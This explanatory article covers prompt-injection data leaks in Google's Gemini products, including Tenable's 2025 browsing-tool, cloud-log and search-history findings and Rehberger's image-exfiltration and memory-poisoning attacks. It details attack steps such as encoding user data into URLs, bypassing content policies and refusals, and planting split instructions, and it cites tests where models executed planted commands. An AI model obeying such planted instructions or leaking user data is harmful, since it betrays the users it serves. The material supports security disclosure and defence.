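# The 2025 data leak through Gemini's browsing tool

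## Gemini's browsing tool, saved information and prompt injection

In April 2025 Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, reported to Google that planted instructions could make its Gemini assistant send a user's location and the facts they had saved with Gemini to an attacker's server. The attack used Gemini's browsing tool, which fetches web pages so that the assistant can answer from their content. Gemini wrote the data into the address of a page on the attacker's server and then requested that page. According to Tenable's advisory, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google reported a fix on 18 June 2025. The wider public learned of the flaw on 30 September from Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), a blog post on three Gemini flaws.

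### The assistant in spring 2025

Google uses the name Gemini both for a family of language models and for the chat assistant that runs on them. The leak concerns the assistant, which people use on a website and in phone apps. Google's *Release updates* (2025), a running list of changes to the assistant, shows roughly how quickly it gained features over the winter. From 20 February, every user could upload documents for it to read. On 13 March, Google connected one of its models to Calendar, Tasks, Photos, YouTube and Maps, so that a single request could draw on several of them. By April 2025, the assistant could also place calls and send WhatsApp messages on Android phones. Paying subscribers could have it look back through their past chats, and anyone who opted in could let it read their Google search history.

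Gemini could also access the web. Deep Research, a mode that reads many websites and writes a long report from them, became free to try on 13 March. Google warned in February, however, that its experimental 2.0 Pro model had no access to real-time information. Tenable does not name the model version it attacked.

The leak required an assistant that had information about its user and could also contact any website. Assistants with only one of these features are fairly ordinary.

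### How Gemini fetches a page

A language model only produces text and cannot open a network connection, so a chat assistant relies on ordinary software to fetch web pages. The model triggers that software with a tool call, a request in a fixed format that gives the name of a function and the values to run it with.

When a user pastes in the address of a news article and asks for a summary, the software passes the request to the model along with a description of the available functions. Before answering, the model writes a call to the fetching function that includes the article's address. The software recognizes the call, runs the function and adds the article's text to the model's input. The model then writes the summary, which may be the only part the user notices.

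Gemini's call to its browsing tool took two values, an address and an instruction for handling the page, such as summarizing it. Tenable's *The Trifecta* explains that the company's researchers learned this from "Show thinking", which displays the model's reasoning and steps. The model writes the address. It usually copies the one the user supplied, but it can enter any address it can compose, including one that nobody has used before. The software therefore has to check the address, and Tenable judged that Gemini's browsing tool did not sufficiently check either the destination or the purpose of a request.

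Google's documentation does not specify which machine contacts the website when the Gemini app fetches a page. Google's overview of its web crawlers describes programs called fetchers, which typically make a single request on behalf of a user and run in data centers around the world. As of May 2026, a companion list included fetchers for the research tool NotebookLM and for agents that navigate the web from Google's own infrastructure, but none for page fetching by the Gemini app. Google notes that the list is not exhaustive. *Gemini iOS app traffic revealed through undocumented user agent*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, cites an analyst who found in October 2025 that most Gemini traffic identifies itself to websites with the single word "Google". This is consistent with the requests coming from Google's servers but does not prove it.

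The closest thing to an official description of the browsing tool covers a different product, URL context, which developers can switch on when they build on Gemini models through Google's programming interface. *Google Gemini URL Context*, by the software developer Willison (2025), described it as a new feature that August, four months after Matan's report. According to Google's *URL context*, the tool first looks for a page in a stored index and fetches a live copy only if the page is missing there, so the owner of a site whose pages Google already holds may never see a visit. The index lookup would explain why *Google's new URL context tool*, by the marketing agency Dejan, describes Gemini as relying on Google's index rather than on live browsing.

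An attacker needs the tool to make a live request, because reading a stored copy sends nothing to the site. An address that contains one person's details will almost certainly be missing from any index, so a tool built on the two-step design would then go to the live site. It is unknown whether the app's browsing tool had that design in April 2025, but Tenable's researchers recorded a live request from it arriving at their own server.

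If the request came from Google's machines, as seems most likely, the user's computer never contacted the attacker, so a security program on the user's laptop or a filter on an office network would have had no request to block.

### Gemini in Chrome

Some press reports on the leak confused the browsing tool with Gemini in Chrome, an assistant built into Google's web browser. The names are easy to confuse, and one of the other two flaws Tenable reported involved a victim's Chrome search history. Gemini in Chrome reads the page already open in the user's browser tab. An August 2025 copy of Google's help page *Use Gemini in Chrome* calls it "a separate experience from the Gemini web app" and limits it to some Mac and Windows users in the United States. The browsing tool is part of the Gemini assistant, works from any browser or phone, and requests a new copy of the page.

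Chrome had a Gemini shortcut in March 2025. According to Google, a user could type "@gemini" and a question into the address bar, and Chrome would redirect them to the Gemini website for the answer. The shortcut was a quicker way to reach the ordinary assistant and did not let Gemini see the user's tabs.

### Saved information and location

Saved information, which researchers also call Gemini's memory, consists of facts about a user that Gemini stores and can use in later conversations. Google introduced it on 19 November 2024 for English-speaking subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid tier. On 13 March 2025 Google began extending it to non-paying users and to more than 40 languages, but not to Workspace or Education accounts, which employers and schools manage. Matan wrote to Google on 16 April, about five weeks after this expansion began.

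A user can save information by typing it into a form or by asking Gemini to remember it during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives fairly harmless examples: the user wants vegetarian recipes, does not own a car, or teaches English. People also save their names, employers and current projects so that Gemini can give them better help with work. Tenable lists name, job title and affiliation among the details that the flaw could expose. The amount at risk depended on how much a user had saved, and for a user who had saved nothing, the flaw could expose only their location.

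Users can see all of their saved information, and each entry stays until they delete it. When the feature launched, they could view, edit and delete entries on a "Saved Info" page. A later version of the help page lists the same controls under "Personal context" in the settings menu, along with a switch that turns the feature off. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) uses a newer name, "Instructions for Gemini", though "Saved Info" remains in some regions.

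Gemini also labels replies that draw on saved information, in a list of sources under the answer, although Google concedes that the label sometimes appears by mistake. Users can see from the label that Gemini consulted the entries, but not whether it sent them elsewhere.

Users have less control over location. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* in force that spring (Google, 2025) defines it as the general area that Google infers from the user's device, IP address, or home and work addresses in their Google account. Gemini uses it to answer questions such as what the weather will be. According to Google's help pages, the Gemini website shows the current location at the bottom of the menu, and users can let the site use their device's precise location instead. By August 2026, Google stated that it always collects location from people who use Gemini.

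Tenable does not specify how precise a location could leak. The made-up user in its advisory lives in "San Francisco", which suggests a city, but an invented example is weak evidence. In its 2026 notice, Google promises to blur the location stored in a user's activity record to an area of more than three square kilometers with at least 1,000 users. According to the same notice, Gemini can use a precise position, with the user's permission, to find the nearest coffee shop, so the blurring does not guarantee that the model uses only the approximate location.

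### Why fetching a page sends data

To load a web page, the visitor's software sends the page's address to the server. The address can include a query string, the text after the question mark, which lets visitors pass small pieces of information to the site. A search engine, for instance, receives the user's search words this way. Whoever runs the server can read and log the query string.

The query string can carry any text. Web addresses permit only a limited set of characters, so software replaces the others with codes that begin with a percent sign, such as %20 for a space and %2C for a comma. In the advisory's sample address, Tenable's invented user appears as "John%20Doe%2C%20San%20Francisco", followed by further details in the same style. Any web server can decode this text automatically, so the encoding doesn't hide the data.

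The server does not need a real page at that address. It receives the data whether it returns an error or some unremarkable text for Gemini to summarize. Encrypting the connection does not protect the data, because encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic and the attacker controls the receiving server.

Security researchers use "exfiltration" to mean the movement of private data to a party who should not have it. Gemini's browsing tool may have escaped attention for so long because fetching pages seems only to bring material in. Tenable calls the tool "a blind spot". Earlier leaks had depended on images and links that Gemini displayed in the chat window. Google had by then put considerable work into securing that window, but a tool call can send data out before the window shows anything.

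### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The leak happens only if something prompts the model to write the wrong address. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, can do this. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) defines direct prompt injection as an attacker entering malicious commands into the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the commands are in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation.

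Tenable distinguishes direct from indirect injection in nearly the same way, except that in its description of direct injection the user pastes in a prompt that the attacker wrote. This is the relevant version for a data leak, because an attacker who types commands into his own Gemini account can extract only his own saved information. To reach somebody else's, he has to persuade that person to paste the text or place it where that person's Gemini will read it. Tenable notes that the indirect route usually takes some persuasion too, such as getting the victim to ask for a summary of a malicious page. But people routinely ask assistants to summarize pages, while pasting in a stranger's instructions ought to make most people hesitate.

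Indirect injection works because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the saved facts and the text of a fetched page as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). The user's part can be tiny. In a sample that Google gives for its developer tool, the fetched pages account for 10,309 tokens and the rest of the input for 27. Developers can mark where outside material begins and train the model to disregard commands in it. This helps, but the model only tends to respect the boundary, and a cleverly worded passage can still get it to follow a command. Conventional database software allows a firmer separation, because a program can send the command and the data by separate routes, and the database will never run the data as a command.

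*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes a case from the same winter in which the confusion occurred despite a safeguard. Gemini generally refused to run sensitive tools, such as the memory tool that writes new saved information, while it was processing untrusted material. In the post's example, a user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document had Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain false facts if the user replied with a word such as "yes", followed by an offer to say more about Einstein. When the user accepted the offer, Gemini treated the reply as the user's own request and stored the false facts.

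The researcher reported this to Google in December 2024, and Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. The attack wrote to a user's saved information without sending any of it out, but it got past the safeguard by making an attacker's instruction look like the user's own.

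## 2023 to early 2025: Google closes the leaks through images and links

Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red and planted the false facts in Gemini's memory, had by then been reporting data leaks in Google's AI products for more than a year. Most of the leaks worked through images. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products in which he had found the same image flaw, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Five of the eleven belonged to Google: Bard (later renamed Gemini), the research tool NotebookLM, and three products used mainly by programmers (Vertex AI, AI Studio and Colab).

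The flaw comes from the way a chat window displays a reply. Models often write in Markdown, plain-text formatting that the window turns into headings, links and images. When a reply contains a Markdown image, the user's browser requests the image's web address as soon as the reply appears, without a click. An attacker who gets instructions into the chat can have the model write an image address whose query string carries text from the conversation to the attacker's server.

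Rehberger reported this flaw in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building AI applications, on 30 August 2023, and Google accepted it as a security issue 22 minutes later. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* that Google seems to have fixed it by no longer rendering links and images in the model's replies. He thought this was probably the best possible fix, since the product didn't need them. Google rated the flaw high in impact but low in likelihood. Rehberger agreed, because Vertex AI had no feature that pulled outside content into the chat, so a victim would have had to paste in the hostile text.

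### The attack on Bard

Bard got such a feature that September, when Google launched Extensions. These let the chatbot read a user's Gmail, Drive and Docs and search YouTube, flights and hotels. Rehberger and the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake successfully attacked it less than 24 hours after the launch, according to Thacker (2023).

Rehberger describes the work in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. He first asked Bard to summarize some older YouTube test videos he had made, and it followed the instructions in them. He then turned to Google Docs, because an attacker can share a document with someone who never asked for it. If that person later searches their files through Bard, the document's text can end up in the chat.

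Bard displayed Markdown images, but its website sent browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. The policy allowed images from few sources besides Google's domains, so the browser would not contact an attacker's own server.

However, Google lets the public run programs on some of those domains. Apps Script, its tool for automating documents and spreadsheets, gives each script its own web address under a Google domain. Rehberger wrote a script that copied any query string it received into a Google Doc he controlled, and he found a setting that let anyone call the script without signing in. The browser requested the script's address as if it were an image hosted by Google.

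Rehberger disguised the planted text in the shared document as a notice from a legal department. It contained instructions for Bard to print an image address ending in the first 20 words of the conversation, a number the attacker could choose. He included worked examples because Bard, unlike the chatbots he had attacked before, needed them to put the words in the right place. He got it working on the tenth try. In his demonstration, the user chats with Bard, brings the shared document into the chat and sees an image appear, while the opening words of the conversation arrive in the attacker's document.

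Two other researchers, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, independently found the same leak that month during a Google bug-hunting contest for its AI products. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes how they had Bard copy the latest email in an inbox into an image address. They typed the request into Bard themselves, so their test showed how data could get out but not how an attacker could plant instructions. As their server, they rented a Google Cloud machine, which also had an address under a permitted domain. Bard then refused every request that mentioned this domain, so they used a forwarding address on google.com and disguised the spelling of the server's name. Google paid them $20,000.

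Rehberger reported his version on 19 September. He asked for an update on 19 October because he wanted to present the attack at a conference, and Google told him it had fixed the flaw.

Rehberger could not work out how Google had fixed the leak. The list of permitted image sources had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that a new filter stopped the model from putting data into an image address. In *Hacking Google Bard*, Willison wanted to know how the fix worked and how robust it was. The question was fair, because Carta and Gardner had already bypassed one Bard filter by respelling an address. Rehberger did not explain the fix in his later posts, although in 2024 he treated the image leak in Google's chatbot as closed.

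### Colab, NotebookLM and AI Studio

Colab, Google's service for writing and running code in a browser, gained an AI assistant in 2023. Rehberger extracted its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and found that Google had told the model not to display images. He got around this by having the model join fragments of text that formed an image only when assembled. He reported the leak on 29 November 2023, and Google fixed it and closed the ticket in January.

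At that point a victim still had to paste the hostile text into Colab, and Rehberger considered the severity low. He reported the leak anyway because he expected Google to start giving the assistant the contents of users' notebooks, which would let an attacker plant instructions in a shared notebook. He notes in Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) that Google did this some months later, when the image leak was already gone. Google paid him nothing for the report.

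NotebookLM answers questions about documents that the user uploads, so hostile text could reach it from the start. In Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, Rehberger demonstrated this with a customer list in which one customer, Sarah, had written instructions into her own description field. When the user asked about Sarah, NotebookLM displayed an image whose URL contained another customer's email address and code. A second test showed that instructions in one document could make NotebookLM send out sales figures from another. An attacker therefore needed to control only one field in one record, roughly the access any customer has when filling in a profile.

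Rehberger reported the NotebookLM leak on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed it but had not fixed it when he published his findings 132 days later. The attack had become less reliable by then, though it still worked when he retested it shortly before publishing. *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2024) drew attention to the case on 16 April. The NotebookLM team then contacted Rehberger, and by 19 April it had fixed the image leak.

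In August 2024 he found an image leak in AI Studio, Google's platform for trying out its models, where he had found another earlier that year. He wasn't sure whether an old fix had failed or the hole had always been there, since AI Studio had no Content Security Policy to restrict where images came from. This exploit was simpler than the earlier ones because he asked the model directly for an HTML image instead of coaxing it into writing Markdown.

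Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* demonstrates the attack on a batch of employee performance reviews, one of which contained planted instructions. The model inserted a separate image for each review and put the file's name and a summary of about 60 words in the image's address. Splitting the data over many requests lets an attacker take far more than one address can hold. Rehberger made each image a single transparent pixel so that the user would not see it. He also got the attack to work from text shown in the frames of a video.

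Google's security intake team gave him no date for a fix, so he tagged Logan Kilpatrick, who works on AI Studio at Google, in a public post. Kilpatrick replied on 7 August, and within 24 hours AI Studio was showing image code as plain text.

Google fixed both the NotebookLM and AI Studio leaks within days of public attention. Two cases cannot establish that publicity caused the speed, and Google fixed Vertex AI and Colab without publicity. Rehberger complained that Google had sorted, fixed and rewarded similar findings differently. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, about one in six of the more than 140 reports about its generative AI products led a product team to act, a rate similar to that of its wider bug-reporting program.

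### Links in Colab

A link can leak data the same way an image can, except that the user has to click it. Google kept links in Colab but put a google.com forwarding address in front of each one, so that a user who clicked saw a confirmation page before leaving for an outside site.

Rehberger found that the confirmation page appeared only for sites outside Google. Links to Google Meet calls and Apps Script programs opened directly, and a Meet link could connect a victim to a scammer. He built a notebook whose hidden instructions made the assistant talk like a pirate, ask for personal details and offer a link. Clicking the link sent the user's name and email address, along with the notebook's source code, to his script. He had used the same weakness against Bard in 2023. In both products, Google's safeguard allowed addresses under its own domains, including those where anyone could host a program.

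### The block on sensitive tools

Google closed the leaks through images and links, but prompt injection itself was still possible. In June 2023, Rehberger reported that text hidden in a Google Doc could make the AI writing feature in Docs produce a scam message, and in December 2024 he still listed the issue as unresolved. Gemini did limit which tools a hostile document could trigger, a defence that took effect before output reached the chat window.

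In November 2023, while the product was still called Bard, Rehberger showed the chatbot material with planted instructions to call its Extensions. It ran several at once, including those for flights and hotels, but not the Workspace Extension, which reads the user's email and documents. He inferred that if untrusted content had entered the chat during a turn (one message from the user and the reply to it), Gemini would not call tools that reach private data in the same turn. He noted that other companies had not yet adopted this approach.

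The rule is sensible because an attacker's email can contain instructions to search the victim's Drive for something interesting, and a request to summarize that email could otherwise set off the search. But the block lasts only one turn, while the email's text stays in the conversation, which the model rereads each time it replies. When the user types something new on the next turn, no outside content has just arrived, so the tool is available again and the attacker's instruction is still in the input.

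Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how Rehberger exploited the gap, a technique he called delayed tool invocation:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email with an instruction to be carried out at the user's next request.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the email, and the instruction enters the chat. Gemini does not call the Workspace tool.
3. The victim asks something else. Gemini now calls the Workspace tool and does what the email requested.

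In his test, the email contained a request for a document about cats from the user's Drive, and on the second turn Gemini found the document and printed it in the chat. The user had not asked for the document or approved the search.

The attacker gained nothing from this directly, because the text appeared only on the victim's screen. The attacker still needed a way to send the text out, and Google had closed the one through images. Rehberger therefore judged the impact limited when he published the technique in 2024, but he added that it would be high if "a new data exfiltration vulnerability" turned up or if Google gave Gemini a tool that could write or post content. Google had known about the technique since November 2023 and confirmed that it was tracking the issue, but Rehberger could not find out how the company planned to address it.

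Every fix has a drawback. If Gemini kept the block in place for the rest of the chat, a user who had read one email with it could not ask it to find a related file. Rehberger recommended having the user confirm every sensitive tool call once untrusted content is in the chat. That preserves the feature but interrupts the user more often, and people who see many confirmation requests tend to approve them without reading.

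### The attack on Gemini's memory

The saved information feature gave Gemini a tool that could write data. Rehberger paid for a month's subscription to test it, and the delayed method worked again, this time through the uploaded document about Einstein. The trigger words included "yes", "sure" and "no", so declining the offer to hear more about Einstein would also have stored the false facts.

Google classed the problem as an abuse risk and rated its likelihood low, which is reasonable because the victim has to open a hostile document in Gemini and then continue the conversation with one of the expected words. Gemini also showed a notice linking to the saved entries whenever it stored something, so an attentive user could spot and undo the change.

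The low impact rating is harder to accept. Rehberger objected that the attack could affect an individual significantly, because a false entry can influence later conversations unrelated to the document. He also expected such attacks to become more likely as models handled longer texts, since a hidden instruction is harder to spot in a long reply. Google left open whether the product team would fix the issue anyway.

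The attack became public in February 2025. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the organization's official views. It overstates the damage by calling the corruption permanent, since the user can delete the memory entries. However, Google based its low rating on a case in which no data left the account.

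Two months earlier, Rehberger had given a more general warning in *Trust No AI*. Besides images and links, the paper lists tool calls as a way for data to leak, under a heading about web browsing. His example was an attack on ChatGPT that stole a user's email through a plugin for Zapier, a service that connects apps. The makers responded by asking the user to confirm before the plugin sent an email. Rehberger advised developers to show users what a tool is about to do, and with which data, before it runs. The paper reports no such leak in Gemini, but it described the general method four months before Tenable's report to Google.

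### Gemini's defences in spring 2025

By the time Matan and his colleagues examined Gemini, Google had tightened the chat window considerably. In *The Trifecta*, Tenable lists the defences that its researchers ran into:

- Gemini no longer displayed Markdown images, so a browser had no image address to request. This goes further than the 2023 fix for Bard, which still displayed them, and it is unclear when Google made the change.
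- Links in Gemini's replies led to a google.com address first, much as in Colab. A redirect puts a step between the user's click and the outside site, but it does not remove data from the link.
- Gemini cut short output that looked suspicious.
- In some cases it refused to answer when it detected the patterns of a prompt injection.

In June 2025, Google described similar measures, including cleaning Markdown and removing web addresses it called suspicious. The refusals were probably the least dependable of the four, since they rely on recognizing an attack by its appearance, and Carta and Gardner had got past a refusal in 2023 by changing the spelling.

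Google also tried to keep hostile text from reaching Gemini. In 2024, after the security company HiddenLayer published other weaknesses in Gemini, Google told SC Media, a security trade publication, that the spam filters in Gmail and Drive and its cleaning of user input helped block planted instructions. It also said it had no evidence of attackers using those weaknesses to harm users. A spam filter can stop an unwanted email or shared document, but not a web page that the user asks Gemini to read.

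Tenable's researchers credited Google with making it hard to get data out through Gemini's replies, but according to their advisory, the protections against image and link leaks did not cover the browsing tool.

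## December 2024 to early April 2025: instructions planted in cloud logs and search history

Rehberger had planted his instructions in emails, documents and videos, which a user knowingly opens or searches. Before reporting the browsing flaw, Matan found two ways to get instructions to Gemini through records that software keeps automatically. One used the logs of an organization's cloud services, and the other used a person's Google search history. Neither required the victim to show Gemini anything that visibly came from a stranger.

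### Writing into someone else's log

Google Cloud rents out servers, storage and ready-made services to other organizations, and Gemini Cloud Assist is the Gemini assistant in its control panel. According to Google Cloud documentation from April 2025, the assistant was still in preview, was free, and could explain log entries, among other things. A button on an entry opened the assistant's panel with a bulleted summary of what had happened. Google Cloud's *Set up Gemini Cloud Assist* instructs administrators to enable the assistant for a project and give each user the necessary roles, so the flaw affected only organizations that had chosen to use it.

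A log is a running record of a service's activity. For each page request, a web service typically records the time, the address, the result and the User-Agent, a line of text in which the visitor's browser identifies itself. Nobody verifies this line, so anyone who sends a request with a simple script can put a paragraph of English there instead, and the service will record it.

Tenable became interested when its researchers noticed that Cloud Assist was reading the raw text of log entries, not just summary data about them. They set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs whenever a web request arrives, and sent it a request with instructions in the User-Agent line. Google's logging service stored the request. When the researchers, acting as an administrator, asked about the entry, Gemini's summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link to a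 fake page that asks for login details. Tenable's video of the test shows the attacker obtaining the victim's credentials.

A log entry consists of named fields, with each value in quotation marks and curly brackets around groups of fields. Inside the User-Agent field, the attacker's text would look like an odd browser name. Tenable therefore began the text with the punctuation that ends a quoted value and closes the brackets, so that everything after it appeared to be outside the log entry, where the user's request to Gemini would normally be.

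Attackers have long used the same method against databases, typing a quotation mark into a web form so that the rest of their text runs as a command. A database follows exact rules, so the quotation mark either ends the value or doesn't, whereas the brackets only make a language model more likely to read the text in a particular way. Tenable does not report how often the attack worked or whether it would have worked without the brackets.

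Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well a similar method works on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They generated artificial log entries for attacks such as password guessing and database break-ins, and added planted text to the fields that an outsider controls. They had the model classify the events, summarize them or recommend a response. One kind of planted text imitated the end of the log and then declared the event harmless. Without defences, it corrupted 96% of the summaries of 120 malicious entries, meaning that the model left out the attack, played it down or called it harmless. A direct order to ignore previous instructions corrupted only 7%, and text that imitated encoded data corrupted none, so the model was able to describe these attacks correctly.

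The same imitation succeeded in only 17% of cases when the model had to classify each entry. A summary gives the model more freedom, since it has to decide what is worth mentioning. Defences helped with summaries, but none was sufficient:

| Defence added to the prompt or output | Summaries corrupted by the imitated log ending |
|--|--|
| None | 96% |
| Labelling each field as untrusted data | 75% |
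| Labelling, plus a filter for suspicious words | 27% |
| Labelling, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 38% |

These figures come from one small model and invented logs, and the planted text was meant to hide an attack rather than display a link, so they don't show how often Tenable's attack would have worked on Cloud Assist. But they make it less surprising that a change of punctuation was enough.

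### What the administrator saw

According to Tenable's advisory *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, any question that made Gemini search the logs could trigger the attack, so the administrator did not have to select the poisoned entry. One example was a question about the latest function execution. Another, from the company's blog post, was a request to find out why an app worked for the administrator but failed for some users. That question leads Gemini to look for unusual requests, such as the attacker's.

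The link appeared openly in the answer, but its origin was harder to see. Cloud Assist shortened the prompt it displayed and showed the full text, including the log entry, only if the user clicked "Additional prompt details". An administrator who did not click saw a link in a reply from Google's assistant, inside Google's control panel. The planted text was still in the log entry, but people use the explain button to avoid reading the entry themselves.

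Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service that could receive the attacker's text, including web apps, virtual machines, storage and load balancers (which spread traffic over several servers). The attacker had to be able to reach the service over the network but needed no permissions on it, presumably because Google also logs requests that it refuses. An attacker could therefore "spray" the same request at every public service they could find and wait for an administrator to ask Gemini about the logged request. Tenable adds that logs were the best case it found, and that other text Gemini reads, such as the descriptions attached to cloud resources, could also be a problem.

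Kerkhofs's *Log poisoning in AI agents* (2026) later reported the same entry point in OpenClaw, an assistant that can act on a user's email and computer. It found that OpenClaw copied the User-Agent line and another header into its logs without cleaning them, which let in nearly 15 kilobytes of text, or a couple of thousand words. Matan also examined Microsoft's Azure Copilot and concluded in *Read Between The Logs* (2025), a conference talk abstract, that it did not yet seem mature enough to be susceptible.

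### The untested attack on cloud assets

Tenable also described a more serious attack, in which the planted text instructs Gemini to list all of an organization's public resources, or to look for mistakes in its access permissions, and to put the results in a link's URL. Tenable said this "should be possible" because Gemini could query the Cloud Asset API, which lists a customer's Google Cloud resources, but published no test of the attack. The advisory also mentions unauthorized actions and elevated access as possible outcomes, again without a demonstration.

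The scenario is worth taking seriously. Google Cloud's 2025 overview of Cloud Assist lists a customer's asset inventory, monitoring data and security recommendations among the subjects the assistant can answer questions about. According to a 2026 version of Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist*, the assistant has the same permissions as the person who queries it. This limits the loss to what the victim can see, but people who investigate logs often have broad access. "Elevated" access can therefore only mean more access than the attacker had before, up to the limit of the victim's own rights.

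However, the button alone probably could not have produced this leak. According to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*, the logging service sends Gemini only the text of the chosen entry, and the reply includes no information from other entries or resources. This documentation is later than the flaw, so the product may have worked differently in December 2024. If it worked the same way, the attack would have needed an administrator to ask a question in the chat panel, where the assistant could consult the asset inventory.

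Even there, Gemini would have had to read an instruction in a log and then make a further query that the user never requested. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested whether models will do something comparable. Shah built a debugging agent that reads cloud records and can run commands to fix problems, and planted commands in 32 records. In the main test, the agent's standing instructions allowed it to run commands to investigate and fix issues. Over five trials per record, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command as written, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 54% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 86%. Another model, Devstral 2, justified running a planted command by saying "The resolution is documented in the logs".

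Shah repeated the test with an instruction to report findings without making any fixes. Gemini's rate fell to about 2%, but Llama's was still 30%. A request to explain a log entry is closer to this second test, which is evidence against Tenable's scenario. However, a query that only reads a list of assets is milder than most of Shah's planted commands, so a model might be more likely to run it. Shah did not test Cloud Assist or any other commercial assistant. The test agent could attempt any command, so Shah treats the results as an upper limit for products with fewer tools.

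Shah also ran the planted records through security filters from the large cloud companies. Google's filter, Model Armor, flagged none of the 32 records, though it flagged the same text without the log formatting. The timestamps and error messages apparently made the instructions look like ordinary technical records. It is unknown whether Cloud Assist used Model Armor or a similar filter when Tenable tested it.

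Even if every step had worked, the administrator would still have had to click a link containing the stolen list. Press coverage gave the scenario more prominence than the evidence supports. *Gemini bugs could have given attackers access to cloud assets* (Bovenizer, 2025) put it in the headline, and Matan's own talk abstract listed the theft of resource data after phishing, as the "worse" possible outcome. Tenable demonstrated only the phishing and rated the flaw Medium.

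### Search history as a source of instructions

On 4 April 2025, Tenable reported the second flaw, in a feature Google had launched three weeks earlier. Google's announcement, *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025), described the feature as an experimental model that tailored its replies to the user's past searches. A user who asked where to go on holiday, for instance, might get suggestions based on places they had recently looked up.

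The attack could work only on users who had selected the model from a menu, had allowed Gemini to read their search history and had the "Web & App Activity" account setting on, which lets Google keep that history. Google did not offer the feature to people under 18, to Workspace or Education accounts, or to anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

A Google search is only a request for a web address, and any web page can send its visitor's browser to any address. A page can therefore make a visitor's browser run a search that the page's owner has written. If the visitor is signed in to Google, the search goes into their history beside the ones they typed themselves. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, the advisory on this flaw, sets out the attack in roughly these steps:

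1. The victim visits a page that the attacker controls, and a script on the page directs the browser to a Google search for the attacker's text.
2. The script waits just long enough for Google to record the search, then interrupts the browser before the results page can load.
3. The script repeats this with other searches while the victim is still on the attacker's page.
4. At some later time, the victim opens Gemini with personalization on. Gemini reads the search history, including the planted entries, and follows the instructions in them.

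The interruption kept the victim on the attacker's page so that the script could run more searches. It was necessary because Google seemed to record a search only when the whole browser tab went to the search address. Tenable found that an iframe, a small window embedded in a page, did not work.

Google had apparently become stricter about this since 2013. That year, in *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues used an invisible iframe to plant searches in people's histories, which pushed chosen websites up in those people's personalized results. They could plant about 50 searches a minute before Google took the activity for automated copying. The attack also worked on people with long histories. When the researchers took 729 successful attacks that relied on recent searches and repeated them on ten volunteers' accounts, 97% still worked. About 78% of the attacks meant to have a lasting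 effect also still worked.

Xing and colleagues pointed out that browsers could not prevent this kind of attack. Browsers stop one website from reading another's pages, but they allow a website to send visitors to another, and only the service that records the visit can decide whether to trust it. In 2013, a forged search could at most change the ranking of some results. Gemini's personalization made forged searches more dangerous because it passed the same search history to a model that could treat a search as an instruction.

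### Splitting, flooding and the greeting

Gemini did not process searches that were too long or that contained certain characters, so Tenable's researchers split their instructions over three searches. Tenable does not specify the length or the characters. In the first search, the researchers addressed Gemini by name and told it to obey what followed. In the second, they defined a made-up word to mean the user's saved information. In the third, they told Gemini to respond to a particular greeting by printing a link with the made-up word in its address.

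Each part looks fairly harmless, and the second doesn't even mention a link or a website. The split worked because Gemini read the history as a whole and put the parts back together. Splitting the instructions also made the attack less reliable, since all three parts had to be in the history. Tenable's published script chose one of the three at random for each search, so all three take five or six searches on average to appear.

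The victim's own searches were another obstacle, because three planted lines could easily get lost in the long history of somebody who uses Google all day. Tenable therefore flooded the history with many copies of the planted searches, which made the attack "much more reliable" against active users. Tenable gives no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Flooding also made the attack easier to notice, because the user could open their search history at any time and see a long run of strange searches addressed to Gemini.

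The attack began when the user typed "Hello". This suited the attacker because many people begin a chat that way, and it separated the theft from the visit to the malicious page, perhaps by several days. Rehberger had relied on an ordinary "yes" for a similar reason, but he needed the user's reply to get past a block on sensitive tools. Gemini used no sensitive tool in the search attack because it already had the saved information and location in its input and only had to write them into a reply.

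Citron had promised that Gemini would use the search history only when its models judged it helpful, and a greeting hardly requires it. Yet in Tenable's test the planted searches determined the answer to a greeting, so this judgement did not protect the user. Either the history was already in the model's context before it made the decision, or the model wrongly decided that the history would help.

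Gemini answered the greeting with a "Click here" link whose address contained the saved information. The data was in the path, the part after the website's name, rather than in a query string, but a server can log both. Tenable says the data that could leak includes the user's name, location, preferences and past activities. Nothing left the account until the user clicked the link. Tenable does not say whether the experimental model first sent the link through a google.com address, as Gemini otherwise did.

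### How the two attacks compare

| | Cloud Assist | Search personalization |
|--|--|--|
| What the attacker needs | A cloud service that he can reach over the network | A web page that the victim visits while signed in to Google |
| What the victim must do | Ask Gemini about the logs, click the link and enter login details | Visit the page, later greet Gemini with personalization on, and click the link |
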